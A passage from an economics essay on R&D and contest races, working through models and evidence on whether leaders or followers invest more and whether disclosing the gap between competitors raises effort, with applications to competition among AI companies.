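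We can add this doubt about feasibility to the two-step race, setting the discount rate to zero to simplify the algebra. If the firms know that the project is feasible, each starts at an effort of 0.36. When one completes the first step, the leader's effort rises to 0.38 and the follower's falls to 0.25.

Now suppose that either both steps are feasible or neither is, and that the firms initially put the chance of feasibility at 80%. While the firms are level, each one's effort is 0.36 times its current estimate of that chance, so each starts at 0.29. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, showed that effort is also proportional to this estimate in a race with one breakthrough.

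As time passes without success, the firms become more doubtful. After a little over four years, a feasible project would have had a one-in-six chance of producing nothing so far, while an infeasible one would certainly have produced nothing. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

(0.8 × 1/6) / (0.8 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.4

Each firm's effort has now fallen to 0.14. If one of them then completes the first step, both learn that the project is feasible. The follower raises its effort to 0.25, and total effort more than doubles. If the same success had come on the first day, when the follower was working at 0.29, the follower would have slowed down. A rival's success makes the follower work harder only if the follower had previously put the chance that the project is feasible below about 70%.

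Some firms may already have given up by the time a rival succeeds. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, found that firms invest less as they become more pessimistic, and may leave the race. Extra competitors make each firm work harder at a given level of confidence, but they also make confidence fall faster, because everyone sees more failed attempts.

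*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) models a race in which firms can stop and restart. Suppose a year of full effort has a 20% chance of completing a step if the project is feasible. Under the paper's equations, a laggard that sees its rival succeed then stays in the race only if the prize is worth more than about 18 times the cost of that year of effort.

Raising the prize above this threshold can make firms stop sooner. If the prize is worth slightly less than 18, the first firm to succeed will have the rest of the race to itself, so both keep trying until their belief falls to 38%. If the prize is worth slightly more, the first to succeed will face a competitor, so both give up when their belief falls to about 50%.

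The threshold also affects whether a leader wants its rival to know about a breakthrough. Dosis and Muthoo noted that a leader would announce a breakthrough quickly below the threshold, to drive the laggard out, but would prefer to hide it above the threshold. Choi suggested that his model might help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations.

Dosis and Muthoo give an example from physics. In 1986, Bednorz and Müller reported superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a temperature at which it had seemed impossible. After another team presented materials that superconducted at around 90 kelvin, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. Many of them were probably newcomers, so this is better evidence that news of feasibility attracts entrants than that it makes those already behind work harder.

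News that a rival has done something new can make a follower work harder even if the news is false, as long as the follower believes it. Hussain described how an announcement of cold fusion in 1989 set off a rush of attempts to reproduce it. Most failed, and research tapered off. A ranking that only reorders familiar achievements would show a follower that it is behind without giving it any new reason for hope.

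### Knowledge that can win by itself

In the two-step race, a leader that stops working can't win. Doraszelski considered research in which past work can still produce the discovery, such as growing cultures of bacteria in a laboratory. One of the existing cultures may succeed even if the laboratory starts no more, so a leader with many of them can ease off. He called this the pure knowledge effect.

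A simplified version starts from the earlier race with one breakthrough and a discount rate of 0.1, in which each firm chose an effort of 0.70. If one firm's past work now gives it an extra hazard rate of 0.5 at no further cost, this leader cuts its effort to 0.53, while the follower raises its effort to 0.75. The leader still wins 58% of the time.

The follower speeds up because waiting is now riskier. It also expects to keep up the extra effort only briefly, since the race will probably end soon.

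In Doraszelski's full model, knowledge also grows with effort and may decay. When the hazard rate rose in proportion to knowledge, the follower outspent the leader in every case he could solve reliably. For a given amount of combined knowledge, total spending was lowest when the firms were level, the opposite of the result in the two-step race.

Followers often lost even when they outspent the leader. In one simulation, the follower started with no knowledge and the leader with 1.5 times the level at which both would eventually settle. The follower outspent the leader throughout, although its own spending fell over time. It won 14% of the races that ended almost immediately, and only 28% when longer races were included.

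The results change if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. In that version, the follower outspent the leader from every position in only 13% of cases. In 74% of cases, total spending peaked when the firms were level. A follower with little knowledge often held back on spending until it had accumulated more.

Doraszelski also assumed that knowledge and current effort add to the hazard rate separately. He acknowledged that if knowledge were useful only when combined with current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, which would favour increasing dominance. An observer therefore needs to know whether the leader's past work could win the race without much further effort.

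His example of the Human Genome Project is less convincing. The project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome in 1998. But Celera was the underdog, so the project's response shows a leader reacting to a threat, not a follower trying to catch up.

### Copying instead of catching up

A follower that can copy the leader's work has less reason to do its own. Suppose that in the two-step race, with a discount rate of 0.1, the follower has a hazard rate of 0.5 of copying the leader's first result, in addition to the hazard rate from its own research. The follower's effort then falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The leader raises its effort from 0.47 to 0.54 because it now has less time before it loses its advantage.

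Copying raises the follower's chance of drawing level before the leader wins from 35% to 55%, and if it does draw level, both firms will work at 0.70. An observer who saw only the follower's budget might wrongly conclude that the follower was discouraged. Copying also makes an early lead less valuable, so the firms start more slowly, at 0.26 each instead of 0.35.

Doraszelski found that when the loser can immediately copy the finished invention and earn as much as the winner, the race becomes a waiting game in which both firms invest too little. With the numbers used in the one-breakthrough example, each firm would choose an effort of 0.23, lower than the 0.36 a lone firm would choose, because each hopes to copy the other's discovery.

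### Gambling from behind

In Liu's model, the follower takes risks because it could never win through steady work. A follower that could win that way may also take risks, because it has less to lose than the leader.

In the two-step race without copying, the follower's position is worth 0.055, and drawing level would raise this to 0.304. Suppose the follower finds a shortcut that will either complete its next step immediately or destroy its project. It should take the shortcut if the chance of success is above 18%. The leader's position is worth 0.53, and its next step wins a prize of 1, so it should take the same shortcut only if the chance is above 53%.

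A gamble can also give a contestant who is behind a reason to keep working. For example, suppose a tournament has a prize worth 10, and a contestant with 7 points can do one more week of work at a cost of 1. A safe method adds 2 points. A risky method adds 6 points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds fewer points on average.

If the contestant expects its rival to finish with 8 points, it should use the safe method and win. If it learns that the rival will finish with 12, the safe method can't win, but the risky one offers a 20% chance of a prize worth 10, which is enough to justify the week's work. The contestant therefore works as hard as before but switches methods. Without a risky method, it would have stopped working.

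### Losing something already held

A firm can usually drop out of a patent race and lose only what it has spent, but a state may not escape the consequences of a rival's success so easily. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. If it had succeeded, the Soviet Union's existing nuclear weapons might have lost much of their value. American spending on military research doubled between 1981 and 1987, while the defence budget as a whole grew by 38%.

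The two-step race suggests that a state in this position would not speed up on finding itself behind. The table compares each side's effort when the loser gets nothing with its effort when the loser's payoff is -1, a loss as large as the winner's prize.

| Position | Loser gets nothing | Loser loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left each | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Leader, one step left against two | 0.47 | 0.75 |
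| Follower, two steps left against one | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Level, one step left each | 0.70 | 1.32 |

The threat of a loss nearly doubles effort in most positions, but a side that falls behind still cuts its effort by about 30%, as it did without the threat. *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) reported a similar pattern, in which countries tended to spend most when they were level, the leader outspent the laggard, and both spent more when the laggard caught up.

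The loss does make a follower less likely to quit. With a fixed cost of 0.04 a year, the follower in the original two-step race quit. Adding a loss of 1 for the loser raises the value of catching up from 0.27 to 0.48, so the follower stays. Fear of defeat can explain why a state remains in an expensive race. Explaining why a state would speed up after falling behind, as the United States did after Sputnik, also requires something else, such as news that changes the state's beliefs about what is possible.

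### What to check before predicting discouragement

The answers to these questions will often be uncertain, but even a rough answer can change the prediction.

| What to check | Discouragement is more likely if | Discouragement is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| What the news reveals | the follower already knew the project was feasible | the follower had serious doubts |
| The leader's past work | it pays off only with continued effort | it could win the race by itself |
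| Overtaking | the follower must draw level first | one success could put it in front |
| Quitting | continuing is expensive and quitting is safe | quitting leaves the follower exposed to a loss |
| Available methods | only slow, steady work is possible | a risky method could close the gap |

If the follower can copy the leader, its spending doesn't reliably show whether it has given up. An observer should also check how quickly the follower has reproduced the leader's earlier results.

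## Do firms, athletes and laboratory subjects behave as the models predict?

A direct test of a race model has to measure each rival's progress and effort, and what each knows about the other. Companies rarely publish their progress or effort on individual projects, so most studies of real competitors use patents, new products or victories in place of effort. That can mislead, because a follower that copies the leader can progress quickly while doing little research of its own. Laboratory experiments can measure all three, but only for people playing simple games for small sums.

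### Drug companies and their rivals' budgets

Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), could observe effort. Ten drug companies, five American and five European, gave them confidential figures on 20 years of spending, broken down by narrow research programme, such as work on a single class of blood-pressure drugs. These companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

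The study tested whether a company spent more on a programme when its rivals did. Companies may also increase spending together because a scientific advance has made the whole area more promising, so the researchers had to separate this effect from responses to rivals. Their most successful method was to take the 100 most cited life-science papers of each year and treat the publication of each as the start of a race.

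Cockburn described the results in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, his chapter of a 1999 book from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation. A company's spending on a programme in one year almost entirely predicted its spending the next. Its sales of similar drugs had a small effect. Cockburn reported no correlation with rivals' spending, although there was a weak one according to the original abstract.

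This is good evidence that drug companies don't simply match each other's budgets. It is much weaker evidence about leaders and followers, because the study compared each firm's spending with its rivals' spending, not with how far ahead or behind the firm was. Even in the two-step race described earlier, the firms' efforts would be only weakly correlated, because they move in opposite directions when one firm gets ahead and in the same direction when the follower catches up. Weighting each position by how long it lasts on average gives a correlation of about 0.2. Adding the fixed cost that makes the follower quit changes it to about -0.5. Cockburn made a similar point about a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally good opponent and gives up, which would also leave little correlation.

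Cockburn and Henderson also tested whether one company's success left less for the others to discover, as it should in a winner-take-all race. They found instead that a company whose competitors produced 10% more patents per research dollar than average produced about 2% more than average itself. They attributed this to companies learning from each other's research, though an advance that their controls missed could also have helped everyone at once. Either way, there is no sign that the first success used up the opportunity. As Cockburn noted, drug research offers many prizes, so it may not be much of a race, even though it is the standard textbook example of a patent race. The data cover only drug discovery, and companies may compete differently in development and testing.

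### Why trailing disk-drive makers innovated more

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the disk-drive industry, where firms competed to store more data in the same space and it is easier to say who is ahead. *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the firm with the highest storage density could take a large share of its rivals' sales. Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, after controlling for technological opportunity, difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants. Rivals should matter less in those cases, which supports the view that competition was part of the cause.

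This conflicts less with the discouragement effect than it first appears to. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarizes Lerner's evidence as showing that laggards close to the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. Followers may have had good reason to continue when the gap was small and been driven out when it was large. Because of these exits, the followers still in the data are disproportionately the ones that kept innovating, and Lerner's allowance for firm turnover may not remove all of this bias.

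The leader may also have been holding back. Lerner linked his results to Reinganum's 1983 model, in which a firm with a profitable product can have less to gain from replacing it. To see why, take the race with one breakthrough, where each firm chose an effort of 0.70, and suppose one of them already earns 0.1 a year from an old product until somebody makes the discovery. At a discount rate of 0.1, that income would be worth 1 if it lasted forever, the same as the prize, so without a rival the firm would do no research. With a rival, it works at 0.62 to protect itself. The rival works harder, at 0.68, but slightly less hard than when neither firm had any income.

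Igami (2013) found evidence for this explanation in data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms adopted new technology later than entrants did, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Igami estimated that fear of losing existing sales explained at least 51% of the delay. The estimate depends on his model of the industry, and an established firm is not always the technological leader. Still, it suggests that much of the difference between leaders and followers can come from the leader's own incentives.

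Lerner's study therefore supports the action-reaction pattern, in which the follower innovates more than the leader. It doesn't show that firms worked harder after falling behind, because it measures innovations rather than research budgets, and a follower may find improvements easier once the leader has shown that they are possible. The question in the forum post is whether AI companies would behave the same way. The answer depends partly on how much a leading company's new model would take sales from its old one.

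### Scientists who fear losing a race

Scientists who finish second usually keep their income but may lose the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules such as proteins, in *Race to the Bottom*. These biologists deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which also records objective measures of quality. Clancy noted in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the data measure both effort and quality unusually well.

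Hill and Stein found that structures that looked more scientifically promising beforehand attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible, even though promising structures might also be harder to solve well. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures added since the archive opened in 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

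In their model, a scientist weighs the benefit of improving a result against the risk that somebody else publishes it first. Suppose a project reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of its full quality after t years, a rival publishes at a hazard rate of 0.25 per year, and the loser gets nothing. The scientist should then publish after 1.6 years, at 80% of full quality. If the rival's hazard rate doubles to 0.5, the scientist should publish after 1.1 years, at 67%.

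The best time to publish depends heavily on the loser's reward. If a team beaten to publication still gets half the credit for its work, the best time at the higher hazard rate is 2.2 years, when quality has reached 89%. Hill and Stein also found, in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), that real losers keep a good deal of the reward. Winners received more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Teams evidently still hurry somewhat even when finishing second brings a worthwhile reward.

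The evidence on quality is more useful for thinking about safety than for determining whether leaders work harder than followers. It comes from comparing more and less competitive projects, so it doesn't show how scientists responded to news of a rival's progress. An early finish also doesn't show that a team worked harder each week, since the scientist in the example finishes sooner only by ending the work earlier.

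### Athletes who can see the score

In sport, everyone can usually see who is ahead. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifting competitions, where athletes announce a weight before they try to lift it. The announcement shows how much risk an athlete has chosen, whether or not the lift succeeds. Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. Those near the top of the ranking performed worse than expected, possibly because of pressure.

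The athletes' behavior partly agrees with the models in which followers gamble. In those models, a rival with less to lose should be more willing to gamble, but the athletes furthest behind took fewer risks than those close behind the leaders. Perhaps they had no realistic chance of lifting enough to win a medal.

Basketball offers a more direct test of whether a small deficit motivates people. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) analysed more than 18,000 professional games and found that teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead. They argued that being slightly behind made players try harder.

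Later evidence gives little support to Berger and Pope's finding that being slightly behind can help a team win. Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it only in the professional men's seasons that Berger and Pope had used, and not in other seasons, college games or the women's league. I expect any general benefit from being slightly behind to be small. A win also doesn't show that the trailing team tried harder, since its opponents may have relaxed or its coach may have changed tactics.

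### Measuring effort directly

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 races between pairs drawn from 94 people. In each round, each player invested 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who tied shared it. If both invested in the same round, each received an extra point, to represent what firms learn from one another's research. Players could see each other's progress and past choices.

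Some pairs started level and others started with a gap of two or four points. Some began near zero and had a long race ahead, while others had already covered half the distance. Luck played no part in progress, so the model makes stark predictions. Level players should invest 2 each, and once the gap reaches two points, the follower should quit and the leader should invest only 1. (At a gap of one point, both should randomize.)

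| Position | Predicted effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader, at least two points ahead in the prediction | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower, at least two points behind in the prediction | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Effort levels rank in the order the model predicts, but the differences are much smaller than predicted. In the long races, a leader and a follower together put in about 30% less effort on average than two level players, whereas the model predicts 75% less. Players were also more active overall in the short races, although the model predicts that distance to the finish doesn't matter.

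Most of the followers' extra effort was wasted, because players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Some of that effort was probably a mistake, since a player who should invest nothing can only err by investing too much, and one who chose at random would invest 1 on average. Mistakes can't fully explain why leaders overinvested, because they invested more than both the prediction and this random average. Leaders may have felt they had to keep defending their position because followers hadn't quit.

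Experience brought followers in the long races closer to the prediction. They averaged 1.10 in sessions that began with long races and 0.59 in sessions where players had first completed five short ones. There was no similar improvement in the short races, so the effect may depend on what players have practised, and a company in a new technological race may have no comparable practice.

Earlier experiments fit the models less well. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's multi-stage race, in which progress depends partly on luck. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap between players as predicted. Tied players invested more near the end, but Zizzo noted that investment tended to rise with progress anyway. Kassab and Xie may have found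 a closer fit partly because players in their game could see more easily that a lead was decisive.

Kassab and Xie also described experiments by Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) and Silipo (2005). Breitmoser and colleagues studied races with repeated prizes and found that people's behaviour changed less with the rules than standard theory predicts. A theory in which people usually, but not always, choose the better option fitted the results much better. Silipo let rivals cooperate and found that level players were more likely to do so at the start but tended to stop as the finish approached. Rivals who are level may therefore not compete intensely if they can cooperate instead.

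Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz (2018) tested step-by-step innovation in the laboratory. According to Kassab and Xie, tougher product-market competition made players who were level with their rivals invest more and those who were behind invest less. This is better evidence for the escape-competition and Schumpeterian effects than the curve in the British patent data, because the experimenters changed competition themselves and observed the response in each position. The experiment doesn't measure how large either effect would be in a real industry.

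### Quitters and fighters

An average can also hide opposite responses among followers. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) studied 96 students who competed in pairs over two periods. In each period, a player chose an effort from 0 to 55, and the computer added a random number to produce a score. Both players saw the scores after the first period. In one version, the player with the higher total at the end won a single prize of 300.

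Here the model predicts that leaders and followers will make the same effort in the second period. An extra point of effort matters only if it changes who wins, and that is equally likely for both. With the experiment's numbers, each should choose an effort of about 45 if they are level, 27 if the gap is 40 points, and 6 if it is 80.

Effort fell as the gap widened, but less than predicted, and it fell more steeply for followers than for leaders. Followers also worked less than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period. Much of this difference arose because the average leader worked harder than predicted. The average follower's effort was close to the prediction, so the difference does not by itself show that followers were discouraged.

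Few followers resembled this average. About 24% made no effort in the second period and 23% made the maximum effort. Some of those at the maximum might have gone higher if the rules had allowed it. Followers' choices depended partly on how far behind they were. Among the half who were furthest behind, around 40% quit and slightly less than 20% made the maximum effort. Among the other half, fewer than 10% quit and around 30% made the maximum effort. This spread matters more than the average for predicting how a single trailing rival will respond.

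In another version, Klein and Schmutzler gave a separate prize of 150 in each period, so the first result did not count toward the second. The model predicts an effort of about 23 from everyone. Followers instead worked about 6 points harder than leaders who had made the same first-period effort. Klein and Schmutzler called this a revenge effect and suggested that winning may feel better to someone who has just lost.

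Whether followers increase their effort may therefore depend on whether their deficit carries over to the next contest. A company that loses customers to a rival's product but can start level on the next one resembles a player in the two-prize version. If the lead also gives the rival better data or more computing power for the next product, the one-prize version is the closer match.

Kassab and Xie showed every player the gap, as did Klein and Schmutzler. We can learn from their results how people behave when they know they are behind, but not how hard the same people would have worked without knowing.

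## Does telling contestants where they stand raise total effort?

When contestants learn the size of the gap between them, they can work hard if the race is close and ease off if it isn't. If the same contestants have to guess the gap, they must choose one level of effort for every possible gap. Disclosure raises total effort if the average of the efforts they choose when they know the gap is higher than that single level. Whether it is higher depends on how quickly the burden of effort rises as they work harder.

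*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) analyses this question for two equally able contestants who compete for a fixed prize over two stages. A contestant's score in each stage is effort plus luck, and the higher total over both stages wins. Only the organiser sees the scores after the first stage. Before the tournament starts, the organiser commits to revealing those scores fully, partly or not at all.

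As in Klein and Schmutzler's experiment with a single prize, the theory predicts that both contestants will choose the same effort in the second stage. That effort is usually high if the gap is small and low if it is large.

### Why the shape of the cost curve matters

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the gap after the first stage is equally likely to be small or large. Extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.40 per unit if the gap is small and by 0.05 if it is large. These figures correspond to gaps of about zero and two if the difference in the two contestants' second-stage luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Contestants add effort until the burden of one more unit equals its expected benefit. Those who don't know the gap use the average benefit, 0.225.

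The table shows the result for three cost curves.

| Cost of effort e | Cost of one more unit | Effort, gap hidden | Effort, small gap disclosed | Effort, large gap disclosed | Average effort with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e²/2 | e | 0.225 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| e³/3 | e² | 0.474 | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.428 |
| (2/3)e^1.5 | √e | 0.051 | 0.160 | 0.003 | 0.081 |

When effort e has a cost of e²/2, disclosure moves effort from lopsided contests to close ones without changing the average. With a cost of e³/3, the cost of an extra unit of effort rises faster and faster, so learning that the contest is close can't raise effort much, while learning that it is lopsided can still lower it a lot, and average effort falls. With a cost of (2/3)e^1.5, the cost of an extra unit rises more and more slowly, so learning that the contest is close raises effort a lot, and average effort rises.

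Aoyagi proved a general result that the effect depends on how the marginal cost of effort rises. If it rises at an increasing rate, telling contestants nothing about where they stand produces the most effort and telling them everything produces the least. If it rises at a decreasing rate, the opposite is true. If it rises at a constant rate, no announcement policy changes average effort.

It is hard to know which curve applies to a real industry, and Aoyagi noted that economists have not reached general agreement. A company that already uses all the chips and engineers it can get might resemble the e³/3 case over the next few months, because it could slow down much more easily than it could speed up. Over several years it could build and hire, so its costs might be quite different.

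The answer also depends on whether effort means work done or money spent. If the costs in the example are sums of money, disclosure raises average spending with all three curves. For e³/3, spending rises from 0.036 to 0.044 even though the amount of work falls, because concentrating work in the close contests is expensive. Someone tracking research budgets could therefore conclude that disclosure intensified the competition, while someone tracking hours could conclude the opposite. Disclosure also leaves the contestants worse off in all three cases, since each still starts with an even chance of winning but expects to spend more.

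### Rankings, scores and timing

Under Aoyagi's equations, announcing who is ahead but not by how much has no effect on effort. The gap is as likely to be large when one contestant leads as when the other does, so knowing who leads doesn't help either contestant estimate its size. Both still base their effort on the average benefit of 0.225.

This probably understates the effect of a ranking on real competitors, because followers in Klein and Schmutzler's experiment worked less than leaders. But it suggests that publishing scores could have a different effect from publishing an ordered list.

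*When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* finds that the release date of a progress report affects how much total effort changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The change is largest when the report comes out somewhat after the halfway point.

### Effort before the announcement

In Aoyagi's model, contestants who expect an announcement of where they stand don't work harder beforehand to influence it. Extra early effort makes the rival relax if it widens a lead, but work harder if it narrows a deficit. These two effects cancel out when both contestants choose the same early effort.

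The result is different if contestants move in turn. Hinnosaar (2018) found that total effort in such contests is highest when each contestant sees the effort of everyone who moved before. For example, suppose three contestants compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If none can see what the others spend, each spends 0.22, for a total of 0.67. If each sees what those before it have spent, they spend 0.36, 0.26 and 0.17, for a total of 0.79.

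If the others can see the first contestant's effort, the first contestant puts in more to discourage them. They cut back by less than the first one adds, so total effort rises. With only two contestants, however, the total in this lottery is 0.50 whether or not the first one's effort is visible. An AI company reveals this kind of effort when it announces a new data centre, but a benchmark score doesn't show how much effort went into it.

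### When a score reveals ability

Contestants may also learn about themselves from a score. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, assumed that contestants don't know their own ability. If ability simply adds points to the score, Aoyagi's result still holds. If ability multiplies effort, a good score suggests that further effort will be productive.

Suppose each contestant's ability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and each chooses an effort equal to 0.1 times their expected ability. This rule follows from Ederer's equations when effort has a quadratic cost and luck is spread evenly over a wide range, so that the size of the gap between contestants doesn't affect the benefit of effort. Without feedback, each contestant expects to have an ability of 2 and chooses an effort of 0.2, so average output is 0.4.

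If feedback revealed ability exactly, the less able would choose an effort of 0.1 and produce 0.1, while the more able would choose an effort of 0.3 and produce 0.9. Average effort would still be 0.2, but average output would rise to 0.5. Real scores depend partly on luck, so the gain would be smaller.

Disclosure also raises early effort in this model. Each contestant wants a high score so that its rival will doubt its own ability and work less. They all do the extra work even though everyone expects it and nobody is fooled.

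When luck follows a bell curve instead, a large gap again discourages effort, and either policy can do better. In one of Ederer's simulations, disclosure raised total output when the variance of ability was 1, but lowered both total effort and output when it was 0.5. Even someone who trusted the model would need to know how much the competitors' abilities varied before using it.

### When the project may be impossible

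If contestants doubt that a project is feasible, seeing a rival fail gives them another reason to stop, so an organiser might want to hide failures. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, found that hiding them can work, but only if the organiser also changes how the prize is awarded.

Suppose two contestants have two periods to complete a project for a prize worth 10, and the project has a 50% chance of being feasible. Each period of work costs a contestant 0.9 and, if the project is feasible, has a 60% chance of success. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize and the organiser announces successes immediately, both contestants work in the first period. If both fail, each knows that the other failed too, and they lower their estimate of the chance that the project is feasible to 14%. Another period of work is then worth at most 0.83, less than the 0.9 it costs,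 so they stop.

Now suppose the organiser announces nothing until the end. A contestant that fails knows only about its own failure, so its estimate falls to 29%. Given the chance that its rival has already won, another period is worth at most 0.69, so the contestant still stops.

If the organiser hides successes and also splits the prize equally among everyone who succeeds, a rival's success no longer makes further work pointless. Another period of work is worth 0.99, so a contestant that has failed tries again. If the project is feasible, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 84% to 97%.

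However, Halac and colleagues proved that when the first to succeed takes the whole prize, disclosing a success immediately gives the best chance of a discovery. Secrecy makes contestants fear they have already lost. An organiser who can't make winners share the prize should therefore not hide successes.

In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir added a milestone that contestants must reach before they can finish. As in Choi's model, when a rival reaches it, followers learn that the milestone is feasible but also that they are behind. A live leaderboard spreads this news quickly, but while it remains empty, everyone becomes more pessimistic about whether the milestone is feasible.

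For example, suppose two contestants each have a hazard rate of 0.5 per year of reaching the milestone if it is feasible, and initially put the chance of that at 50%. After two years with nothing on the leaderboard, their estimate falls to 12%. If the leaderboard is hidden, a contestant that has made no progress can count only its own failure, so its estimate is 27%. (This assumes that the final stage takes so long that the absence of a winner reveals almost nothing.)

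Bimpikis and colleagues found that hiding progress makes a project more likely to be completed, but that completed projects finish sooner when progress is disclosed. A silent period followed by disclosure did better than either policy alone under their assumptions, which include a prize for reaching the milestone and a final stage that takes much longer than the first. They pointed to the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. It had a live leaderboard, but most teams waited to post their results until shortly before the deadline for the annual progress prize.

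If everyone knows that the project is feasible, news that nobody has reached a milestone encourages contestants, because it means nobody has pulled ahead. Bimpikis and colleagues argued that regular announcements can then work better than constant disclosure or complete secrecy. Between announcements, contestants can hope that they are still level, and each report that the milestone is still unreached renews that hope.

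Contestants may also be unsure what the prize is worth. In *Fighting for Lemons*, the prize has the same value for everyone, but each rival has only a private estimate of it. Losing a round suggests that the winner's estimate is high, which raises the loser's own estimate and partly offsets the discouragement of being behind. Total incentives are therefore higher than if the estimates were public.

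### Contests designed to produce the most effort

*Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2022) derives the most effort an organiser can get for a fixed prize. Contestants together won't spend more on average than the prize is worth, so if the prize is 1 and a week of work costs 0.1, their combined work will average at most 10 weeks.

One of their designs reaches this limit by splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeds within a fixed period and starting again if nobody does. Contestants learn of their own success immediately, but learn of their rivals' successes only when the period ends.

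Suppose two contestants each have a hazard rate of success of 0.15 per week. Under the paper's equations, the period should last 7.3 weeks, and total effort then averages 10 weeks. If the organiser announced the first success immediately, the other contestant would know that it could win only half the prize. Its expected gain from working would be 0.075 of the prize per week, less than the cost of working, so it would stop. Total effort would average only 6.7 weeks.

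In this example, hiding the rival's success raises total effort by half, even though everyone knows the project is feasible. The shape of the cost curve doesn't matter, because each contestant either works or doesn't.

Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, considered work that may become less productive as a contestant does more of it. In the best design, the organiser gives no feedback at first, so contestants who have succeeded don't know it and keep working. After a certain date, the organiser tells contestants immediately when they succeed, and only those who haven't succeeded continue. The organiser awards the prize by a raffle in which early successes earn more tickets than late ones.

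They also showed that this organiser loses nothing by keeping rivals' successes secret while the contest runs. If the organiser's advice to keep working is worth following whatever a contestant learns about its rivals, it is also worth following when the contestant learns nothing about them. The delayed disclosure in their design therefore concerns each contestant's own results and doesn't support publishing a ranking late in a race.

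### When results arrive late

Even full disclosure can't reveal results that don't exist yet. Klein and colleagues model research with delayed results, where investors see all past investments but learn only after a lag whether each one succeeded. The first success takes the whole prize, so a new investor has to worry that an earlier project with a pending result may win it.

Suppose investors initially put the chance that a technology works at 50%, and fund it fully for two years at a hazard rate of 0.5 per year. If results take two years to arrive, investors still put the chance at 50% after those two years, but an earlier project may already be on its way to success. The chance that the technology works and no earlier project will win is only 18%. If investment then stops for two years and every earlier project fails, the chance that the technology works falls to 27%. Because no earlier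 results are still pending, the chance that it works and no earlier project will win rises from 18% to 27%.

An investor who needs a chance of at least 20% would therefore stay out at first and invest later, despite being more pessimistic by then. In the full model, long lags make investment decline, stop and restart. With short lags the breaks disappear, and with no lag investment stays constant until investors lose confidence and stop for good. If AI spending paused or recovered after someone published a comparison, an observer might attribute the change to the comparison when it would have happened anyway.

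### When the publisher wants less effort

The organisers of these contests want more effort or a better chance of a discovery, and they control the prize. An evaluator who fears an AI race may want less effort and can't control the prize or most of what companies know about each other.

The right policy for an evaluator who wants less effort is the one an organiser should avoid, but identifying it requires facts about costs and rewards that an outside evaluator would find difficult to learn. In Aoyagi's tournament, this evaluator should publish every gap if effort costs e³/3 and publish nothing if it costs (2/3)e^1.5. It should hide successes in the winner-takes-all contest studied by Halac and colleagues, but announce them in the example with the shared prize and the 7.3-week period.

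The contestants in Aoyagi's model also don't know any scores, not even their own, until the organiser announces them. AI companies know their own results and can test their rivals' released products, so they may learn little from a published comparison. Aoyagi left open the case in which contestants know their own scores, because their second-stage efforts might then differ.

If an evaluator publishes only the comparisons that seem likely to slow the race, companies that understand this policy will also learn something when it publishes nothing. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator announces large gaps but not small ones. Contestants who hear nothing will infer that the gap is small, and will work exactly as hard as if the evaluator had told them so.

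Ederer noted that when an organiser can see a true result before choosing whether to publish it, contestants are suspicious of silence, which leads the organiser to disclose every result. This reasoning is weaker when the organiser sometimes has no result to publish. An evaluator's silence would therefore reveal less if it often lacked the data for a comparison than if everyone knew it had the results.

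## What do public leaderboards do to effort in online contests?

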